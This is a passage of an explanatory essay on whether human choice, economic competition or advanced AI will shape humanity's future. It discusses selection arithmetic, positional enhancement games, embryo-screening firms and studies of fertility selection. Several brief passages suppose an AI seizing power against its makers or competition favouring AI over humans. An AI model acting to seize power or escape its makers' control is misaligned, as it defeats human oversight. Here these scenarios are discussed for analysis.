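# Whether Competition or Advanced AI Will Decide What Humans Become

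## The question, and how selection works

Human enhancement is the practice of changing a person's body or mind, by genes, drugs, devices or software, to go beyond normal health or ability. Familiar examples are cosmetic surgery and performance drugs in sport. Writers on ethics also discuss drugs for memory and mood, genetic changes that might lengthen life, and treatments that might make people more generous or peaceable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the usual definition, which covers biomedical changes "beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health". Whether a technique counts as enhancement therefore depends on how people use it. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win. This means that governments cannot single out enhancement technologies as a separate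 class, and developers can nearly always point to a medical use when they want to test and sell a product. The means of enhancement may reach the market without anyone deciding that enhancement is a good idea.

Engineers may also learn to build artificial minds as capable as human ones, or to copy particular human minds into computers. If so, humans and their successors will vary far more than humans do now. Much discussion assumes that human values will decide which variants last, because people will argue over which changes are good, and parents, doctors and legislatures will act on the answers. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt this and think the traits and forms that last will be those that win in economic or military competition, or those that suit a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human), whatever people value.

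### Human choice, competition and AI

Human choice decides what humans become if people form a view about what humans should become and the outcome then follows from that view. The view might belong to a legislature, a dictator or most of mankind, and it might be foolish. A lasting tyranny that bred its subjects for obedience would still count as human choice.

Competition determines what humans become if traits last because those who have them outgrow, outsell or outfight everyone else. This happens without anyone weighing up the outcome. Such competition is value-neutral optimisation, meaning that it favours whatever spreads or wins, whether or not anyone thinks it good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a plague in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If a germ killed every mammal, it would have proved the fitter organism, but its victory would not be good.

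Advanced AI decides what humans become if AI systems steer the world by goals of their own. People often confuse this with other ways AI could affect the outcome. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi considers systems that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than humans. If some group of people once chose the goals of such systems, he counts the result as humanity choosing its future, even though machines would then make the important decisions and enforce the rules. The choice might last better under machines than under people, because software need not age or die and its owners could reset a system whose goals had drifted. If an AI seized power against its makers' wishes, neither human choice nor competition would decide the future.

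AI may also be a product of competition. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) compares two invented stories. In the first, a single well-meaning laboratory dominates the market, and its researchers' intentions shape nearly all human-level AI. In the second, many companies adapt AI systems to their own needs, firms with weaker designs copy stronger ones, and the systems that best help their users compete are the ones that spread. Hendrycks thinks the first, happy story is highly improbable. In the second, unhappy one, AI systems would run much of the world, and competition would have decided what they are like.

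Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine with no serious rival, so we could know that one exists without knowing whether human values are in charge. It also need not abolish competition. Like a liberal state, it could contain many agents with different goals while keeping the power to change the terms on which they succeed.

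### Evolutionary futures

Assadi calls the outcome in which competition decides an *evolutionary future*, one where competition between actors takes the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Assadi compares this direction with what the dominant actors would have done if they could have picked the world's course before the competition began. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen if it is a bargain those actors would have accepted.

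The definition does not imply that an evolutionary future is bad. Competition makes a future evolutionary only when it emerges from uncoordinated actions with no common purpose. Businesses may instead compete for customers, and politicians for votes, because somebody set up the contest for a purpose, and humanity could still have chosen a world full of such contests. The distinction can be hard to apply. For example, a country may deliberately create a market in enhancements to bring prices down, then find that rivalry with other countries stops it from closing the market.

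In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that people must approve of a future before it arrives. Workers whose makers had altered them to love work might be content with a world of endless work, but their contentment would not show that anyone had chosen that world. He also concedes that a process nobody controlled might, by luck, produce a future people would have wanted. His written definition would exclude that case. In the interview he emphasizes whether choice was really possible, which is closer to the question of who or what decides.

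Ignorance can also prevent people from choosing their future. Even people who coordinated perfectly would need to know the very long-term effects of their actions, and Assadi leaves open whether anyone could. An outcome that nobody wanted is therefore not by itself evidence that competition produced it.

Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and the geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that a mistake needs someone to make it, and no one was in a position to choose for the species.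 Each family or band may have done the sensible thing given what its neighbours were doing.

Assadi claims only that this account is plausible. The early farmers left no written accounts of their lives, and if farming was better for them than their skeletons suggest, the example is much weaker as a case of people ending up where they did not want to go. It would still be a case of a huge change in human life that no one directed. It also shows that people's individual choices can lead to a result they would not have chosen together. The same could happen with enhancement. Even if every parent chose freely, their choices might produce a population that none of them would have picked.

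### What selection needs

Farming spread by selection, the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies, or gain more resources, become more common. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- Individuals differ (variation).
- Some kinds of individual survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (unequal success).
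- Offspring resemble their parents in how well they do (inheritance).

While all three conditions hold, the population changes. None of them requires genes. Lewontin pointed out that inheritance may be cultural, so a population would evolve just as well if children learned the successful trait from their parents. Selection also doesn't require scarcity or struggle. If two strains of bacteria both grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will make up a rising share of the population.

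Selection can therefore act on anything that varies and passes on its traits. It acts on genes, and it can act on customs, as when farming communities outgrew foraging ones. It can act on firms if profitable methods spread as successful companies expand and others imitate them. It can also act on software, which people can copy exactly and in any quantity. Bostrom uses "reproductive success" in this broad sense, to include the copying of minds in computers and the spread of forms of organisation.

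Lewontin himself warned about this generality, however. When he wrote, biologists had plenty of theory about selection among groups, species and other units besides the individual, but almost no direct evidence that it happened. Meeting the three conditions in principle does not show that selection is strong enough to matter in a given case. A law, a fashion or a deliberate redesign may have a much larger effect.

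Selection at one level can also work against selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that affects particles inside the cell. Mutant particles crowd out normal ones within each cell, but a cell that contains only mutants dies, so the mixture persists. Something similar could happen to a trait that helps a worker against colleagues but harms the firm, or helps a firm but harms the country. A claim that competition will favour a trait therefore needs to specify who is competing with whom.

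*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compared hundreds of measured rates of change in human technology and in animals, and found that culture changes faster per generation. These rates include change from any cause, including deliberate invention, so they don't measure selection alone. But they suggest that a human trait that is taught or bought can spread without new births.

### How fast selection works

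How quickly a small advantage takes over follows from a short piece of arithmetic, which LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter on population genetics, sets out for organisms with one copy of each gene. Suppose that a population contains two types, and that in each generation the favoured type leaves 1 + *s* descendants for every one that the other type leaves. An advantage of 1% means that *s* is 0.01. The odds of the favoured type are its numbers divided by the numbers of its rival. One generation multiplies the odds by 1 + *s*, the next multiplies them by 1 + *s* again, and after *t* generations

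odds(*t*) = odds(0) × (1 + *s*)^*t*

The formula contains only the ratio between the two types, so the favoured type's share rises whether both are growing or both are shrinking.

A type that grows from 1% of the population to 99% increases its odds from 1/99 to 99, or 9,801-fold. With a 1% advantage per generation, the number of generations this takes is the logarithm of 9,801 divided by the logarithm of 1.01, or about 924. The number of years then depends on the length of a generation.

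| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | At 28 years each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 9,200 | about 257,000 years | about 25 years |
| 1% | about 924 | about 26,000 years | about two and a half years |
| 10% | about 96 | about 2,700 years | about 14 weeks |
| 50% | about 23 | about 630 years | about 23 days |

The 28-year figure comes from research on present-day hunter-gatherers, which *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations* cites for genes on the X chromosome. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates a long-run average of 26.9 years from patterns of mutation, which would shorten the 26,000 years to about 25,000. Either way, a trait with a 1% advantage in births would need more than twice the time people have been farming.

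Real advantages can be larger than the 1% used for illustration. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after childhood, but some herding peoples carry genetic variants that preserve it. One such variant is absent from central European remains more than 5,000 years old and now has a frequency above 70% in many European populations. By the simple formula, a rise from 1% to 70% in 5,000 years needs an advantage of about 3% per generation, though the calculation is complicated by humans carrying two copies of most genes. The custom of herding seems to have made the variant useful.

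The fastest example is a virus with a generation of about one day. Researchers infected a macaque with a relative of HIV and gave the animal an antiviral drug twelve weeks later. A resistant mutant, undetectable in week 13, made up about 65% of the virus by week 16 and all of it by week 20. If the mutant began as one copy among 150,000 around the start of treatment, the formula implies an advantage of roughly 56% per generation.

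Such a takeover starts slowly and then speeds up. In lecture notes on population genetics, Barton (2016) gives the example of a variant with a 1% advantage that starts at one in 100,000. It takes more than a thousand generations to become common, then much less time to pass through the middle range, where both types are plentiful. Anyone who waited for the change to become obvious before deciding whether to allow it would have let most of that time pass.

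The arithmetic also assumes that the advantage stays the same, and in human affairs it seldom does. Assadi grants that many practices survive today although they look like competitive handicaps. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, despite its generally better safety record. Part of his explanation is that technology now changes so quickly that different things become advantageous before one way of life can displace its rivals. He expects selection to have more effect again if technical progress eventually slows. That expectation is open to dispute, but shorter generations would reduce the problem even if progress didn't slow. In a modern economy, a 1% advantage could hardly last 26,000 years, but it would be quite ordinary for one to last the two and a half years that much shorter generations would require.

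Minds that could reproduce on that timescale do not yet exist. The best-known proposal is the emulation, or upload, a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain. In Bostrom's outline, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices, then use software to map its neurons and the strengths of their connections. A computer would then run a model of the whole brain. A copy of an emulation would be an adult from its first moment, so Bostrom thinks a population of them could double in days or less. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in general could also multiply quickly, and imagines several generations passing within minutes, which is much faster than the rate in the table's one-day column. Both are conjectures about future machines.

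Whether selection would act on such minds still depends on Lewontin's conditions. Copying software passes on traits almost perfectly, but it also removes the random errors that give living things new variation, and an emulation's owners could check each copy against the original before running it. Bostrom doubts that this would do much to prevent selection, because minds would keep changing as they learned and acquired new abilities. Some of the first people to become emulations would also already be more willing than others to copy themselves many times.

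## Competition among parents and workers for enhancements

People already buy advantages over one another. Some students take stimulants before exams, and parents pay for tutors. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic creates embryos outside the body, can pay a company to rank those embryos by predicted intelligence. These purchases are voluntary, but whether the buyers end up better off depends on how much of the benefit comes at other people's expense.

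### The enhancement game

A *positional good* is one whose benefit to its owner depends on others having less of it. Height is partly positional. A boy who grows five centimetres taller than his classmates may have an edge at basketball, but if the whole class grows five centimetres, he loses that edge and every family still has to buy larger clothes.

Suppose two families can each buy an enhancement for a child. A family that buys it loses 2 units of benefit through expense, risk or discomfort, and the enhancement's only effect is to help the child win things the other child would otherwise have had. If only one family buys it, 5 units of benefit move to that family from the other. If both buy it, the two transfers cancel out. Each cell below lists the first family's result first.

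| | Second family does not buy | Second family buys |
|---|---|---|
| First family does not buy | 0, 0 | −5, +3 |
| First family buys | +3, −5 | −2, −2 |

Buying is better for the first family whatever its neighbours do. It raises the family's payoff from 0 to +3 if the neighbours hold back, and from −5 to −2 if they buy. The same reasoning applies to the neighbours, so both families buy, and each ends up with −2 when it could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither family has made a mistake, and both might vote to ban the enhancement while continuing to buy it until the ban took effect.

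Now suppose the enhancement still costs 2 but is worth 4 to its owner whatever anyone else does, perhaps because it prevents a painful illness. Both families still buy it, but now each ends up with +2 and has no reason for regret.

Most real enhancements would probably mix the two kinds of benefit. Let *a* be the benefit a family keeps whatever others do, *t* the benefit it takes from a family without the enhancement, and *c* the cost. A family gains by buying whenever *a* + *t* is greater than *c*. But once everyone has bought, the transfers cancel and each family is left with *a* − *c*. Free choice therefore makes everyone worse off when

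*a* < *c* < *a* + *t*

If both families used a memory drug worth 1 in itself (*a*) and 5 in competition, with a total burden of 2 (*c*), their competitive gains would cancel out and each would be 1 worse off. A lower price would shrink the loss, and if price were the only burden, a price below *a* would end it. But *c* also includes side effects and hours taken out of childhood, which do not shrink as the market grows.

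The game assumes that both families can pay. If only one can, the richer family ends at +3 and the poorer at −5, which is worse for the poorer family than if both bought. D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

Workers can face the same choice as families. If a law firm promoted whoever billed the most hours, the first lawyer to take a drug that made fourteen-hour workdays possible would gain an advantage. Once all the lawyers took it, the same people would get promoted as before, but everyone would work longer. Unlike the competition among families, this one would benefit an outside party, because the firm would have more hours to sell. The firm would therefore have a reason to encourage the drug's use even if every lawyer preferred to stop.

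Parents' choices can also benefit strangers. In *Public goods and procreation*, Anomaly (2014) calls procreation "the ultimate public goods problem", because each child affects the welfare of many others and some children create value that nobody pays them for. Parents who thought only of their own family would therefore buy too many enhancements that help a child compete for places and too few that mainly help other people.

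### The case for leaving it to parents

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of a market in genetic traits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He complained that biologists tended to treat genetic engineering as a design problem, as though someone had to choose the best kind of person and then produce it. He proposed a "genetic supermarket" instead, where prospective parents would order traits for their own children within certain moral limits. He thought its great virtue was that no central authority would fix the future human type.

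Nozick's genetic supermarket, in which parents choose their children's traits, is a good answer to the fear that the state would decide what people become. It does much less to address the competition in the two-family game, which can arise without state control. Nozick asked whether parents' choices would converge on a few types, but left the question open. A supermarket would keep people varied if parents all wanted different things, but parents with quite different ideals might still choose similar traits if schools and employers everywhere rewarded the same few.

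David Pearce, a transhumanist philosopher who favours using technology to take people beyond their present limits, argues that billions of private decisions by parents would raise the average person's mood from one generation to the next, without any government programme. In *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), a talk published by the group BLTC, he starts from the idea that each person has a partly heritable "hedonic set-point", a level of mood to which they return after good or bad luck. He asks what setting parents would choose for a child on a ten-point scale. In his own straw polls, which he admits are unscientific, most people pick 8 or 9 and a surprising number pick 10. Happy children are more fun to raise, and Pearce thinks they are also more likely to succeed, so even ambitious parents would have a reason to choose a high set-point.

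If Pearce is right, most people would welcome the result even though no one had planned it for the species as a whole, so it would not be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense. Good mood also remains a benefit when people's neighbours have it too, so it belongs with the enhancement worth 4.

Pearce's argument is weak because it assumes that happiness and success go together. If slightly anxious children did better in exams, parents would have to trade one against the other, and Pearce didn't ask about that in the polls. Later research also failed to support Pearce's genetic example, a gene involved in the transport of serotonin. One version of it supposedly made people much more likely to become depressed after misfortune. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested that gene and other popular candidates in very large samples and found no support for the claims. Any genetic influence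 on mood seems to be spread over many variants, which makes selecting for a cheerful child harder than Pearce's example suggests.

A writer at Econlib, an economics website, similarly argues that parents are unlikely to select against kindness because they work hard to teach it, so designer babies should, if anything, be kinder. That seems right about what parents want, but they might choose differently if kinder children kept losing out to others.

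### Obsolete children and other objections

The philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that parents choose a child's genes once, at conception, while the technology keeps improving. Someone born in 2040 with the best genes then available would look for work in the 2060s and would soon be competing with people born in 2045 with better ones. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race" and argues that it could be rational to prohibit enhancements whose positional harms outweigh their other benefits. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), he adds that people might come to see themselves as outdated products.

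His argument depends on fast progress and on genes being hard to change later. A drug or device would not raise the same problem, since its user could switch to the newer version. In *Human Enhancement for Whom?* Sparrow argues more generally that parents, the child and the rest of the world all have legitimate interests in what sort of child is born, and that these interests may conflict.

Jürgen Habermas's objection to designing children would apply even if nobody competed. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) he argues that people whose parents had designed their traits might be unable to see their lives as their own, or to see themselves as the equals of those who designed them. Unlike an upbringing, a genetic programme is not something a teenager can argue with. Transhumanists usually reply that nobody chooses their own genes, that leaving them to chance shows the child no greater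 respect, and that health and a good memory would widen a person's options. This reply works well for traits that are useful in almost any life, but less well for traits chosen to help a child win piano competitions.

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel describes a hormonal arms race over height. As some children took growth hormone, others would feel shorter and ask for it too, until everyone was worse off, especially families who couldn't pay. Public subsidy could deal with the unfairness, so he objects mainly to the drive for mastery, which he thinks erodes our sense that children are gifts rather than projects. He also thinks people who alter themselves to suit a competitive society become less likely to change it.

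Transhumanists often answer conservative objections with the "reversal test" that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise a trait such as intelligence, and also bad to lower it, should explain why the present level is the right one. Otherwise we should suspect a bias towards whatever already exists. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks people are clever enough already, but Sandel's complaint is about parents' attitudes, and it would still apply even if more intelligence were good.

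Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, which enhancement could divide. In *Foreign Policy* in 2004, he asked whether anyone could decline to follow without losing out if some people moved ahead. Bostrom replied to the argument about rights in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He pointed out that societies already give equal legal standing to people of very unequal ability and could extend it to enhanced people.

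Bostrom had already conceded a good deal about the pressure to follow. In *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003), he separated enhancements that only improve a person's rank from those that are good in themselves or help others, and argued that society should promote only the second kind. That is sensible, but someone has to decide which enhancements qualify. If a government subsidised resistance to disease and discouraged extra height, the system would be quite different from Nozick's supermarket.

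Some left-wing critics doubt that demand for enhancements would come from parents' or workers' own wishes. Jonathan Crary opens *24/7* (2013) with American military research on a bird that can stay awake for days during migration. The military hoped to learn how soldiers might do the same, and Crary expects the sleepless soldier to be followed by the sleepless worker. These critics argue that a market rewards traits employers can use, such as stamina, concentration and a tolerance for boredom, and that people who must sell their labour will buy those traits whether or not they value them.

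Defenders of enhancement answer that productive people enrich others as well as their employers. The philosopher Allen Buchanan compares enhancement to literacy, which began as the advantage of a few and became more useful to each reader as others learned to read. Workers' share of such gains would depend on their bargaining power, which neither side can infer from the technology. The little evidence available comes from companies that now sell predictions about embryos. These companies offer predictions of intelligence but not obedience, and at least one has pitched intelligence as a way to get ahead.

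### What companies sell in 2026

Clinics have long tested embryos for extra chromosomes and for diseases caused by a single gene. Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that these tests are well established, but that scientists are divided over newer claims about smarter and healthier children. In the newer method, polygenic screening, a company reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small estimated effects of many variants to produce a score for a trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, and nobody alters its DNA.

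Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* lists four companies that offer this scoring: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Herasight predicts height, longevity and IQ, according to Stein's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* reports that Nucleus charges $8,999 to profile up to 20 embryos. Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

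Some of the marketing appeals openly to competition. Live Science quotes Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, who thought parents would be interested in a test that tripled a child's chance of admission to MIT. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses firms like Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. The founder of Nucleus invokes a rivalry with machines. "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too," he wrote in September 2026, when the company launched a new set of models.

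### How much screening can change

The average gain from implanting the top-scoring of *n* embryos, compared with picking one at random, is roughly

gain = E[max of *n*] × SD × √(*R*²/2)

SD is the standard deviation of the trait, which for IQ is 15 points. *R*² is the share of the trait's variation in the population that the score accounts for. The formula halves it because siblings share much of their DNA, so embryos from one couple differ less in their scores than unrelated people do. E[max of *n*] is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve will typically be. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

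With five embryos and an *R*² of 0.10, the gain is about 3.9 IQ points (√0.05 × 15 × 1.16). Doubling the number of embryos to ten would raise it only to 5.2.

Published estimates fall on both sides of this. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) compares the white paper for Nucleus's new models with a 2019 study in *Cell*. The last column below shows the *R*² at which the formula roughly reproduces each pair of figures.

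| Estimate | Gain with 5 embryos | Gain with 10 embryos | *R*² implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cell*, 2019 | about 2.5 points | about 3 points | about 0.04 |
| Illustration | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 0.10 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | about 5 points | about 7 points | about 0.19 |

Nucleus advertises a larger number, 14 points. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) explains that this is the predicted gap between the highest and lowest of ten hypothetical embryos. The fair comparison is with an average embryo, which halves the figure, because parents who skipped the test would not pick the lowest one on purpose.

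Even the halved figure comes from the company, which tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, using a short reasoning test as the measure of intelligence, and then adjusted for that test's unreliability. Scores work less well for people of other ancestries. Many couples also have fewer than five usable embryos, and the best-scoring one may not lead to a birth.

If the company is right, the expected gain from five embryos has doubled in seven years. That is relevant to Sparrow's fear of obsolescence, but the increase is two or three IQ points, which an employer would struggle to notice in any one person. The effect on a whole country would be smaller still, because IVF accounted for only 2.6% of American births in 2023, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. If each of those babies had gained the illustrative 3.9 points, the average for all newborns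 would have risen by about a tenth of a point.

If every family used the test, children would gain about four points each but, on average, would not move up in class rank. Parents who wanted their child to think more clearly would get a little of what they paid for, while those who wanted a place at a particular university would get nothing.

### What people say they would do

In January 2022, Meyer, Tan and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 6,823 Americans for *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023). They randomly assigned each person to questions about embryo screening, gene editing or preparation courses for the SAT, a college admissions test. People rated how likely they were to use the service to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. The researchers told them to assume that the service was free and, for the two genetic services,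 that it was safe and that they were already having IVF.

| Service | Average likelihood of use | More than 50% likely to use it | No moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 34% | 28% | 41% |
| Embryo screening | 43% | 38% | 58% |
| SAT courses | 69% | 68% | 76% |

The researchers also told half of each group that nine in ten people in their position used the service, and the other half that one in ten did. Those who heard the higher number were more willing to use it, by 5 percentage points for screening and 4 for each of the others. The enhancement game predicts this, but the effect was small and about the same for exam courses as for genetic services. The survey also cannot distinguish people who feared falling behind from people who took the service's popularity as a sign that it was good.

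A place at a top-100 college is a nearly pure positional good. About 3% of final-year school pupils go on to attend one, and the colleges would not have more places if every parent chose a better-scoring embryo. If all of those parents paid to raise their child's chance to 5%, most would not get that increase. Meyer and colleagues note that people might want less inequality overall and still choose a technology that increases it, for their own family's sake. Their study did not test this, but it found more interest in screening among graduates (48%) than among people with less education (40%), which could widen existing gaps if the stated interest led to purchases.

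Later research suggests that these opinions are not very firm. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) found high approval of screening among American adults. According to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, 72–77% approved of selecting for health conditions, but only 30–36% approved of selecting for other traits. In a second sample, Furrer and colleagues showed some people a list of possible concerns, including feeling pressured to use the technology, at the start and showed others the same list at the end. Approval was 28 percentage points lower among those who saw the list first, according to MedBound Times' *Study reveals mixed public opinion on polygenic embryo screening for IVF*, and most of the difference came from people being unsure rather than disapproving.

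### The law on screening and editing

American policy leaves embryo screening largely to private choice, and most of the pressure on companies has come from outside government. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify which embryo would be smartest. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) adds that the decision also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour, and that Nucleus would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. Neither body's view is legally binding. *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* notes that Singapore's regulations do not permit polygenic embryo screening.

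Editing could eventually do far more than screening because it would not limit parents to the embryos they have, but it is much further from the market. Meyer and colleagues expect that changing a trait such as educational attainment might take thousands of edits, and about 70 countries do not permit using edited embryos to make babies. In the United States it is illegal, and Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The only known gene-edited children are three in China. The scientist He Jiankui altered their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and he went to prison for three years.

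Companies are still preparing for a change in the law. Origin Genomics, a New York firm, says it does only research and aims to correct severe inherited diseases. Its founder hopes to produce enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban, and told NPR she has no interest in enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, thinks the private sector's real business is improving babies.

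Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu* reports that a second firm, Preventive, has raised $30 million and considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Its founder says that it has no current plans to implant an edited embryo. The legal scholar R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", with clinics opening wherever the rules are loosest. Wealthy parents could then buy abroad what their own country forbids, and governments would face a choice like the families', since each might hesitate to keep a ban that its rivals had dropped. Some scientists have called for a global moratorium.

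## Whether economic success spreads traits through births

The claim that competition will decide what humans become often depends on the unstated assumption that people who do well in the market also leave more descendants. If they don't, a trait could make its owners rich and still become rarer with each generation. Other people might buy or imitate the trait, but this would have to offset its decline through inheritance for the trait to spread.

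For much of history, richer people probably did have more children. The review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that, in about 15,000 English men's wills from the 16th to the 20th century, the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. Poorer families probably lost more of their children, and richer men had better chances of finding a partner. After industrialisation, the pattern generally reversed across the world, and people with higher incomes had fewer children.

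Natural selection still acts on humans despite modern medicine. Some kinds of people have more surviving children than others, and in rich countries this now depends mainly on how many children they have, because so few children die. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* disputes the naturalist David Attenborough's claim that humans stopped selection when they became able to raise nearly all their babies.

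### Evolutionary disequilibrium

Bostrom argues that human nature is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that the desires we evolved do not maximise our offspring in modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and a woman would donate eggs, but hardly anyone does this. Our ancestors could leave plenty of descendants without wanting descendants in the abstract, because they wanted sex and cared for the babies that followed. Contraception now lets people have sex without having babies. Biologists use the broader term "evolutionary mismatch", which Manus (2018) applies to cases where a new environment no longer favours variants that were once useful.

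Bostrom expects that the mismatch would disappear if technology and society somehow stopped changing. People might evolve a direct wish for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he adds that they might also evolve a reluctance to spend long in education. Customs that favour big families could have the same effect sooner, because they can spread faster than genes. Population would then grow faster than the economy, and average incomes would fall back towards subsistence, as Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798.

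This would be value-neutral optimisation, but the trait that spread would be the desire for children. That desire might be unrelated to being good at a job, and if Bostrom is right about education, it could make people worse at many of the jobs that now pay best.

### Genetic studies of current selection

Researchers can now look for this kind of selection directly. They calculate a polygenic score for each person, like the scores companies calculate for embryos, and check whether people with higher scores have more or fewer children. Most studies have used scores that predict how much schooling a person gets.

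The largest early study, *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017), combined genetic data from Iceland with a nearly complete national genealogy. *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) found similar results in survey data on older Americans, restricted to those of European ancestry.

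| | Iceland | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | 109,120 | 5,987 |
| Years of birth | 1910–1975 | 1931–1953 |
| Difference in children per woman, for a score one SD higher | −0.084 | −0.085 |
| Difference in children per man, for a score one SD higher | −0.054 | −0.079 |
| Implied change in the average score per generation | about −0.03 SD | about −0.03 SD |

These effects are small. Icelandic women in the study had 2.84 children on average, so a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 3% fewer children. For the United States, Beauchamp estimated the loss at about a week of schooling per generation. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and when Beauchamp adjusted for the rest, the estimate rose to between 1.3 and 1.5 months.

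Kong and colleagues made a similar adjustment for intelligence and estimated that the genetic change could be lowering Icelandic IQ by about 0.3 points a decade, if the variants they couldn't measure behaved like the ones they could. But measured IQ in other countries rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the 20th century. Most researchers attribute that rise to better schooling and other environmental changes. A genetic decline of this size could continue for generations without anyone noticing it in test results.

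The British evidence covers more traits. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 scores for 409,629 people of European descent in UK Biobank, a large medical research database. People with scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health tended to have fewer children. UK Biobank's volunteers are not typical of the country, and reweighting the sample to correct for this increased the effects by an average of 48%, though they were still small. For example, among people who left school before 16, those who scored one standard deviation higher for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had about 0.05 more children, according to *The natural selection paper, part 1*, an article explaining the study.

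Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, studied 8,827 white Americans and used their numbers of siblings and grandchildren to extend the analysis one generation back and one forward. In all three generations, scores that went with more education tended to go with fewer children. The pattern therefore began before the American welfare programmes of the 1960s, so those programmes did not start it.

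None of these studies shows that a gene causes anyone to have fewer children, but selection doesn't require that. A variant becomes rarer whenever its carriers have fewer children, for whatever reason. The reason does affect whether the trend will last. In Iceland, Kong and colleagues found that the score was related to the number of children people had only up to age 21 for women and 22 for men. If very young parenthood became rare, this selection might largely disappear. Beauchamp found no clear effect among Americans born between 1948 and 1953, although that group was too small for the result to be conclusive.

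Education and economic success also differ from a high score. Icelandic men with more schooling had slightly more children than other men with the same score, even though men with higher scores had fewer children. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education itself ran in opposite directions for men and women, and cites similar findings from the Nordic countries. A trait that helps both sexes earn more could therefore spread through sons but become less common through daughters.

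Over a longer period, the trend has gone the other way. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* reports a long-term increase in the genetic predictor of schooling, mostly in societies that had no schools or writing. Nobody knows what selection was acting on. Many of the same variants are associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so the increase may have had little to do with schooling.

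### Why higher earners might have fewer children

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain their results with an economic theory of fertility that goes back to Gary Becker in 1960. A higher wage makes it easier to afford children (the income effect), but it also means that parents give up more pay for each hour they spend raising them instead of working (the substitution effect).

Suppose each child takes up a fraction *b* of a parent's working time. A parent with wage *W* and *N* children earns

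*Y* = (1 − *bN*)*W*

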